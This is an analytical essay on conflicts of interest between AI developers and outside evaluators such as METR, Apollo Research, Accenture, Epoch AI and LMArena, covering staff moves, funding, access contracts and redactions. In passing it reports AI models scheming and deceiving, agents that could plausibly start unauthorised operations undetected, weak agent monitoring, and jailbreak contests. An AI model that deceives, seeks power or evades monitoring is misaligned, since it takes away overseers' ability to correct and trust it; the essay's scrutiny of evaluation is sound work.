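Paul Christiano led a safety research team at OpenAI, then left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. He then worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

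His statement was unflattering to his new colleagues. He thinks AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps after several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers, which could make the next improvement faster. He also worries that because developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, the agents might seek power and hide what they have done. He estimated the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these figures are his own beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

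Christiano did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He took the job because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He argued that developers could slow down when necessary and share evidence about how well their safeguards work.

He also wrote that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify. This is a good answer to people who might treat his presence as proof that OpenAI is safe, but they could still do so, and OpenAI could still benefit.

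Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board is weak evidence that evaluators go easy on developers in the hope of future jobs. METR had been separate from the Alignment Research Center for years, and Christiano wasn't leaving a job there. He has also warned publicly that his new colleagues are taking unacceptable risks, which doesn't look like an attempt to please an employer. As a board member, he can question OpenAI's managers and see confidential evidence, but he also takes on duties to the organisation and can publish less of what he learns. The public could end up with a safer company but one less independent critic, and would have trouble telling whether it was better off.

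### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can also lose a source of information when a developer fires staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

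The three researchers rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages to staff about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

At least two of them had worked for evaluators before they joined OpenAI, Korbak at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research. The two led a 2025 paper on checking AI models by reading the models' written reasoning, and Wang was one of their many coauthors. From their earlier jobs, Korbak and Balesni knew what an outside evaluator would want to ask. That may have made them more useful to METR and readier than other employees to share information.

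The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job included talking to METR could still have sent it something that company policy didn't allow. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more harshly because it disliked what METR was learning. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without the investigation's findings or the messages.

The dismissals could affect METR's work even if OpenAI's account is right. An evaluator depends on employees to tell it which documents exist and which official answers are incomplete. Suppose ten employees know about a failed safety test, and each would normally have a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is about 89%. If the dismissals make everyone more careful and each employee's chance falls to 5%, the chance that at least one mentions the test falls to about 40%. The evaluator could then write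 an honest report that leaves out the failed test because nobody mentioned it.

METR's relationship with OpenAI continued after the dispute, and the company named METR among its outside assessors five weeks later. But the dispute shows that an evaluator's own independence isn't enough, because the people who answer its questions work for the developer, which can dismiss them.

### Movement between evaluators and developers

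People also move from developers to evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before starting the team that became METR. Miles Brundage, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, advised OpenAI on policy before founding an institute that promotes independent audits. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining UK AISI as its chief scientist.

A former employee knows how a developer tests its models and where it is likely to cut corners, which an outsider might take years to learn. Former employees may also have friends at the company or a grudge against it, and some keep shares. If a tester still owns $1 million of stock in a former employer, and a damaging report would lower the stock's value by 2%, the tester would lose $20,000 by publishing it. Anthropic's standard against owning equity addresses this problem, but not loyalty or resentment.

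The financial incentive is mostly to work for developers. UK AISI has advertised technical research jobs with pay of up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a few enormous awards raise the average and employees can't always sell their stock. Still, the gap is probably much larger than the $600,000 over three years in the earlier example of a tester who hopes for a job with a developer.

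Some people accept lower pay because they value the independence or think the work matters more. An evaluator that depends on them may keep its staff for a long time, but it may also lose them suddenly if they come to believe, as Christiano did, that they can reduce risk more by working for a developer.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people move between AI evaluators and developers. The known cases are mostly founders and other prominent people, so they are weak evidence about ordinary testers. A useful count would cover everyone who worked at an evaluator in a given year and record which models each person had tested and where they were two years later.

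Unlike most of the analysts who left Moody's for banks, an AI tester who joins a developer may well have examined the new employer's products. If a tester has worked on models from three of the five developers that METR lists, and is equally likely to join any of the five, there is a 60% chance that the tester has examined the new employer's models. An evaluator could lower that chance by keeping each tester on one developer's models, but each tester would then know one company very well and have a single obvious place to look for their next job.

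## Developer money and free access in AI evaluation

A developer can have some influence over an evaluator without buying it or hiring its staff, because testing is expensive and someone has to pay for it. Some evaluators charge developers for their work. Others refuse developers' money but accept free use of their models, or donations from people who own shares in the developers.

### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

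On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

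Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet, so it will pay Accenture directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is a reasonable reason for paying an evaluator, but it doesn't explain the choice of Accenture, which has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

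The fee is small for Accenture. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to the company, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. A client this small gives a firm little reason to risk its reputation. But Faculty is much smaller than its parent, and its managers may care a great deal about this one contract. Accenture's consultants also help other companies adopt Claude, so a harsh verdict on Claude could cost Accenture sales unrelated to the fee.

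Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture probably meets that standard, because losing Anthropic's fees would barely affect it. A nonprofit that received a twentieth as much might not meet it. A rule against financial dependence therefore favours large consultancies, which are also the evaluators most likely to sell the developer something else or resell its products.

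The agreement is less than three months old, so it has had little time to affect any results. METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, also has a team inside the company. If METR and Accenture examine the same risk, readers can compare a paid evaluator's findings with an unpaid one's, though the two organizations also differ in staff and methods.

### Other evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research asks the companies it tests to pay market rates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor payment or help with the cost of using its models, and some decline. No payment depends on the result, although OpenAI can choose whom to hire again.

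In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version even to its own staff. Anthropic published the advice in the system card it issued with the model. This is evidence that an evaluator that believes in charging can be blunt, but the advice was easy for Anthropic to publish because it had since changed the model and could present the problem as largely solved. A warning about the version on sale would have been a harder test for both companies.

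Some commercial testers are paid in a way that rewards finding flaws. Gray Swan AI, an American security company, runs public contests in which people win prizes for making AI models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one contest that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, with some of the prize money coming from developers. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded, including at least some against every model.

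A contestant has no reason to go easy on a developer that sponsors the contest, since a failed attack earns nothing. The developer is more likely to influence the contest through its rules, such as which models take part and what counts as a success. Prizes also suit flaws that a judge can confirm by reading a transcript, so a contest like this couldn't produce an overall verdict on catastrophic risk.

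### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, some of which could take a specialist days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for supporting it.

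In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's agreement had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

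Epoch gave more details later that month in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still preparing this held-out set when OpenAI announced its December score, so nobody outside OpenAI could yet use it to check the result.

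OpenAI could have benefited from the problems without breaking its promise. A company that has the questions and answers can find out which settings, prompts and tools work best on them, and choose between model versions by their scores. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do this.

After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have let the model work for longer, given it better tools or used an earlier and smaller set of problems. The released o3 also differed from the model OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cheated. It is better evidence that Epoch was willing to publish a result unfavorable to its funder, since the score was less than half the one OpenAI had advertised.

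The held-out problems can catch only fairly serious cheating. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points between its scores on 50 hidden problems and 250 known ones. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

A researcher using the usual statistical test would need a gap of about 13 points for a significant result. A model that had memorised the solutions would probably exceed that easily, but one whose developer had only tuned its settings might not.

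Epoch later added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded. OpenAI had 28 of these problems with their solutions, while Epoch held back 20. In January 2026 Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. A model trained on the answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. The result therefore does not support the suspicion of cheating, although the held-out problems may have been easier.

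The best-documented effect of OpenAI's money was on disclosure. For several weeks, people read about a new independent benchmark without knowing that OpenAI, whose models it ranked, had paid for it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems might have refused if they had known. Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would have access to their work, and it now states alongside the results that OpenAI owns the problems.

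### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped create, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the time.

The operators also let developers test unreleased models privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. A developer could publish only the best, much as a bond issuer can when it shops for ratings.

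Developers also got very different amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. To test how much the data helped, they trained a small model with and without them. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test with no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of its training mix. The test uses the same kinds of question as the Arena, so the result doesn't show that the model improved as much on other tasks.

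Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models appeared on the leaderboard, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. But they had also used the private testing, so they could check how it worked. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model and got scores 17 points apart.

The operators replied that any developer could submit as many models as it liked, and that they had announced their policy on private testing in March 2024. They also disputed how much a developer could gain by choosing its luckiest score. They estimated that even 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as people voted on the released model.

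That estimate is plausible for identical copies. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high. But Meta had no reason to submit 27 identical copies. A developer that tries 27 different versions learns what voters like and can then release a model that suits them. More votes won't remove that advantage, because the model really is better at pleasing Arena voters, though it may not be better at anything else.

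In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 called Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, but it was an experimental model that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. When the operators tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd. They said that Meta should have made the difference clearer and that they would tighten their rules. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out, they also agreed to change how they chose which models to show to voters. They rejected the proposal to publish scores for unreleased models, arguing that the public couldn't use those models to check the scores.

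None of this required payment. Developers benefited from the Arena's access rules, and so did its operators, because people visited the site partly to try unreleased models. The distortion came from what developers were free to leave out, not from the visitors, who voted honestly.

The operators have since taken on financial ties as well. They turned the project into a company, LMArena, which raised $100 million in May 2025. One of the lead investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has also invested in OpenAI. In September LMArena began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses, and by December those sales were running at about $30 million a year. This resembles Moody's after its flotation, except that some of LMArena's clients are also the companies at the top of its ranking. A researcher could check whether these companies' scores have changed relative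 to their scores on other leaderboards since they became clients.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR has the strictest published funding rules of the evaluators discussed here. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for its risk assessments or its reports on models. METR says it also can't take donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through charitable funds, which own the money but usually follow the donor's advice about where to send it.

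The rule seems to have been looser once. Barnes wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and these donations made up less than half of its funding. Under those terms, a group of employees with large shareholdings could have become METR's main source of money. The current rule prevents this, although it doesn't mention former employees, who may still hold shares.

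METR's money instead comes from foundations, individual donors and UK AISI, with a small part from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. It has raised large sums without developers' money. In late 2025 it was seeking about $15 million for the coming year, or around $5 million for each of its three main areas of work, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Commitments can cover several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but METR clearly raised far more than it had sought.

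Other evaluators may not be able to copy this, because METR is unusually well known and raised the money in a year when AI risk was constantly in the news. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for the field unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a pooled fund instead. METR also competes with developers for staff. Barnes wrote that pay at developers had risen so fast that fundraising limited whom METR could recruit.

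METR accepts free use of developers' models, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives. Barnes added that several companies give METR continuing free access for research even when it isn't evaluating anything for them. A developer could therefore punish METR for a harsh report by withdrawing free access that METR uses every day.

The money METR has raised partly solves this problem. If a developer stopped providing free tokens, METR could pay to use released models like any other customer. It couldn't buy access to unreleased models, because developers don't sell it. METR still relies heavily on developers' cooperation. Of its 15 model reports between March 2023 and September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models with freely downloadable weights from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

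METR calls the free tokens "significant" but hasn't disclosed their value, which would help outsiders judge how dependent it is. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its confidentiality policy covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as technical secrets. An evaluator may have good reasons for this, since a donor may want privacy and a developer may not want competitors to know what it has shared. But confidentiality makes the size of a tie hard to check, even when the evaluator discloses the tie.

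Free access hasn't stopped METR from publishing findings that developers would dislike. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing. METR has also reported weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents.

These reports make it unlikely that METR simply does what developers want, but they can't show whether METR would have been harsher without the free access. A developer that cares about safety may also welcome a report on weaknesses it can fix, so such a report may not strain the relationship much. A report saying that a developer should stop selling its main product would be a harder test of the relationship.

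### Donors who have invested in AI developers

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still receive money from the developer's shareholders. Bak-Coleman argued in November 2026 that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund the organisations evaluating those companies. On this view, passing the money through a charity doesn't remove the investor's influence.

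Public records support part of the argument. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors it listed included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The donors METR thanks include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants funded mostly by Tallinn.

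METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm. Jane Street bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to filings in FTX's bankruptcy case. The firm's purchase doesn't show that the people who gave to METR own any shares themselves.

These records show who bought shares but not who still holds them. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their holdings into charitable vehicles, and linked to a Forbes report about Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. After such a transfer, the donor no longer profits personally if the shares rise, but the charity has more to give away. If a charity holds $500 million of a developer's shares and a damaging report lowers their value by 2%, the charity loses $10 million that it could have spent on grants, including grants to evaluators.

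A donor's financial interest affects an evaluation only if the evaluator's staff know about it and worry about losing the donations, or if the donor pressures them. Moody's seems to have favoured companies in which its large shareholders had invested, but METR has no owners, and a donor's main power over it is to stop giving. With many donors and $71 million in commitments, METR could probably afford to lose one.

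It's also unclear which way these donors would bias an evaluator. Many AI safety donors give because they think AI could cause a catastrophe. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, although he owned part of a company that trains them. An evaluator that wanted to please a donor like that might exaggerate a danger instead of hiding it. Critics who attack evaluators for their links to effective altruism tend to have this bias in mind, whereas a shareholder would be expected to have the opposite one.

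Bak-Coleman questions whether the public can reasonably trust the arrangement, but doesn't claim to have found a report that a donor softened. The argument relies on METR's own test for conflicts of interest, in which staff imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suggests applying the same test to a case in which shareholders in BP and Shell fund the charities that pay for environmental inspectors.

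Most people would be suspicious of those inspectors, so the comparison fairly challenges how METR's funding looks. Bak-Coleman's other comparisons are less fair. One is to a foundation on smoking that the tobacco company Philip Morris funded, and another is to drug trials that the manufacturer paid for. In both cases the money came from the company under examination, and METR refuses such money.

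METR had answered similar criticism two months earlier. Curi reported in September that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was married to Paul Christiano. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. METR has also said it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials also said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to evaluating models.

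The point about timing is only partly reassuring, because a person usually discusses a board seat for some time before taking it. The point about funding is accurate but doesn't address Bak-Coleman's complaint, which is about developers' shareholders. METR names many of its donors, so outsiders can look up some of their investments, as Bak-Coleman did. But it doesn't say how much each donor gives, so nobody outside METR can tell what share of its income comes from donors with stakes in AI developers.

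## Contracts and reports of evaluators working inside AI developers

METR needs a developer's permission to examine its internal systems, even if it turns down the developer's money. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee. The terms they have agreed since then differ a good deal. METR also published several reports on developers in 2026, under contracts that gave the developers different powers over the text, so we can compare what happened under each.

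### METR's team at Anthropic

The six METR employees whom Anthropic admitted in October have about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that quoted the announcement, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices.

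Anthropic gave up the right to veto these assessments. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly that Anthropic made it remove something, and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

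Suppose METR finds that a safety test misses a certain kind of deception because of a feature of the model's architecture. Anthropic could make METR remove any description of that feature from its report. METR could still publish the finding, tell readers that part of the explanation was missing, and object that the removal was unnecessary. Readers would know that METR and Anthropic disagreed, but they couldn't judge who was right.

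Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help people misuse AI and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and reasoning. The company compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to open its files, whereas METR works inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

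EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability may be the hardest of these to achieve, because nobody outside a developer can rerun a test on a model that only its employees can use. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject, since it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator there.

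### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On 5 November METR published a report on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If so, the company could develop new generations of models faster than outsiders can assess them.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its study of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected, although the company could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to use the models themselves.

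Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks because much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended work could be slower.

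The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

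METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the rate of improvement has doubled and the causes add together, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation, but thought other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

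METR used interviews and internal messages to help interpret these figures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

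The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, the company's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

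This criticism is fair but mild. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would not have guessed how close the company was to the figure it said it hadn't reached, and only someone with the private version could have pointed this out.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them.

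METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The table therefore helps readers see where evidence is missing, but not how strong it was or whether it supported METR's interpretation.

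The missing evidence matters because the published measurements are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's estimate of about a twofold acceleration relies partly on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Someone who knew only the published figures could reasonably prefer a 1.4-fold estimate, and METR can't show them the evidence that might change their mind. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

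Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. This is plausible, since the study was about what speeds up AI research. But Anthropic may also benefit if governments and the public can't see how quickly it is advancing.

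The contract for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. The work started two months before that announcement, so METR was probably still working under older terms. If so, METR's next report on Anthropic will be a better test of the new terms. Those terms might not have protected all of the missing evidence from redaction, because some of it may have concerned model architecture, which Anthropic can still redact.

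### Four METR reports and the developers' power over them

METR's other reports from 2026 came out under different terms. They include the *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), and a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

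| METR report | Developer's power over the text | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Could redact its own non-public information, but not block the report | No important redactions except where noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | The approval requirement |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
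| AI research at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review was openly critical, although Anthropic could have blocked it. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July. But they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

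After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor changes, including some to its methodology, but kept all its conclusions. So a developer's right to veto a review doesn't always prevent harsh criticism. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed.

METR lost no text under the contract with a veto but lost most of its best evidence under the one without, probably because it had more access under the second. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. The November assessment drew on eleven weeks of interviews and internal data. An evaluator with closer access to a developer will usually learn more that the developer wants to protect, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

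METR also published criticism of what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This is some evidence that the criticism changed what Anthropic was going to publish.

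In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but the disagreement remained in the published text.

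### What METR left out of the four-developer report

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four developers, and each developer then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. None of the developers had the right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

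METR said it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it called a subjective judgement. It also said that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. A reader who saw "no important redactions" could easily have assumed that METR had been able to publish nearly everything.

METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It didn't object to redactions unless they were fairly serious, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

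A careful evaluator with no relationship to protect would also drop a claim it couldn't defend, but METR itself listed these omissions among the effects of its relationships. That is worrying because it is direct evidence that a tie affected what an evaluator published. It doesn't show that METR softened its main conclusion, that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

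Companies could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. Suppose six companies join such a study and the two with the worst results drop out. The public report would cover only the other four and give too favourable an impression of the industry, even if every sentence was accurate. There is no evidence that this happened in METR's pilot, but it is hard to rule out because companies could leave silently.

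Because METR decided to avoid comparisons, its report also doesn't show which developer monitors its agents best. A government or business customer may want to know this. But if METR had planned to rank the developers, they might never have taken part, and there might have been no report.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The first projects are narrower than Altman's promise, and each has its own terms.

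Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. It will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they have happened when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

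Apollo plans to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

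A further restriction covers what Apollo learns by talking to staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the system's records or OpenAI confirmed it. If Apollo found no such gap and OpenAI refused to confirm the account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its report, but it couldn't publish what the engineer said.

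The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken and a company should be able to correct an error. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that's hardest to find in documents. Because refusals are made public, OpenAI may be reluctant to use that control often.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another agreement, under which Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security problems. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

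Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two limits. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but it couldn't publish a finding that this model deceived people far more often than the released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which Paul Christiano joined in September. The committee's members will be able to compare the full version with the public one, but they also have duties to OpenAI.

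METR's first project covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well. According to the OpenAI text that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and use transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

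Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will instead share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, OpenAI considered buying a company that it now presents as an independent assessor. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it valued staying separate, though it may also have expected to be worth more later.

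### Too little access or too much closeness

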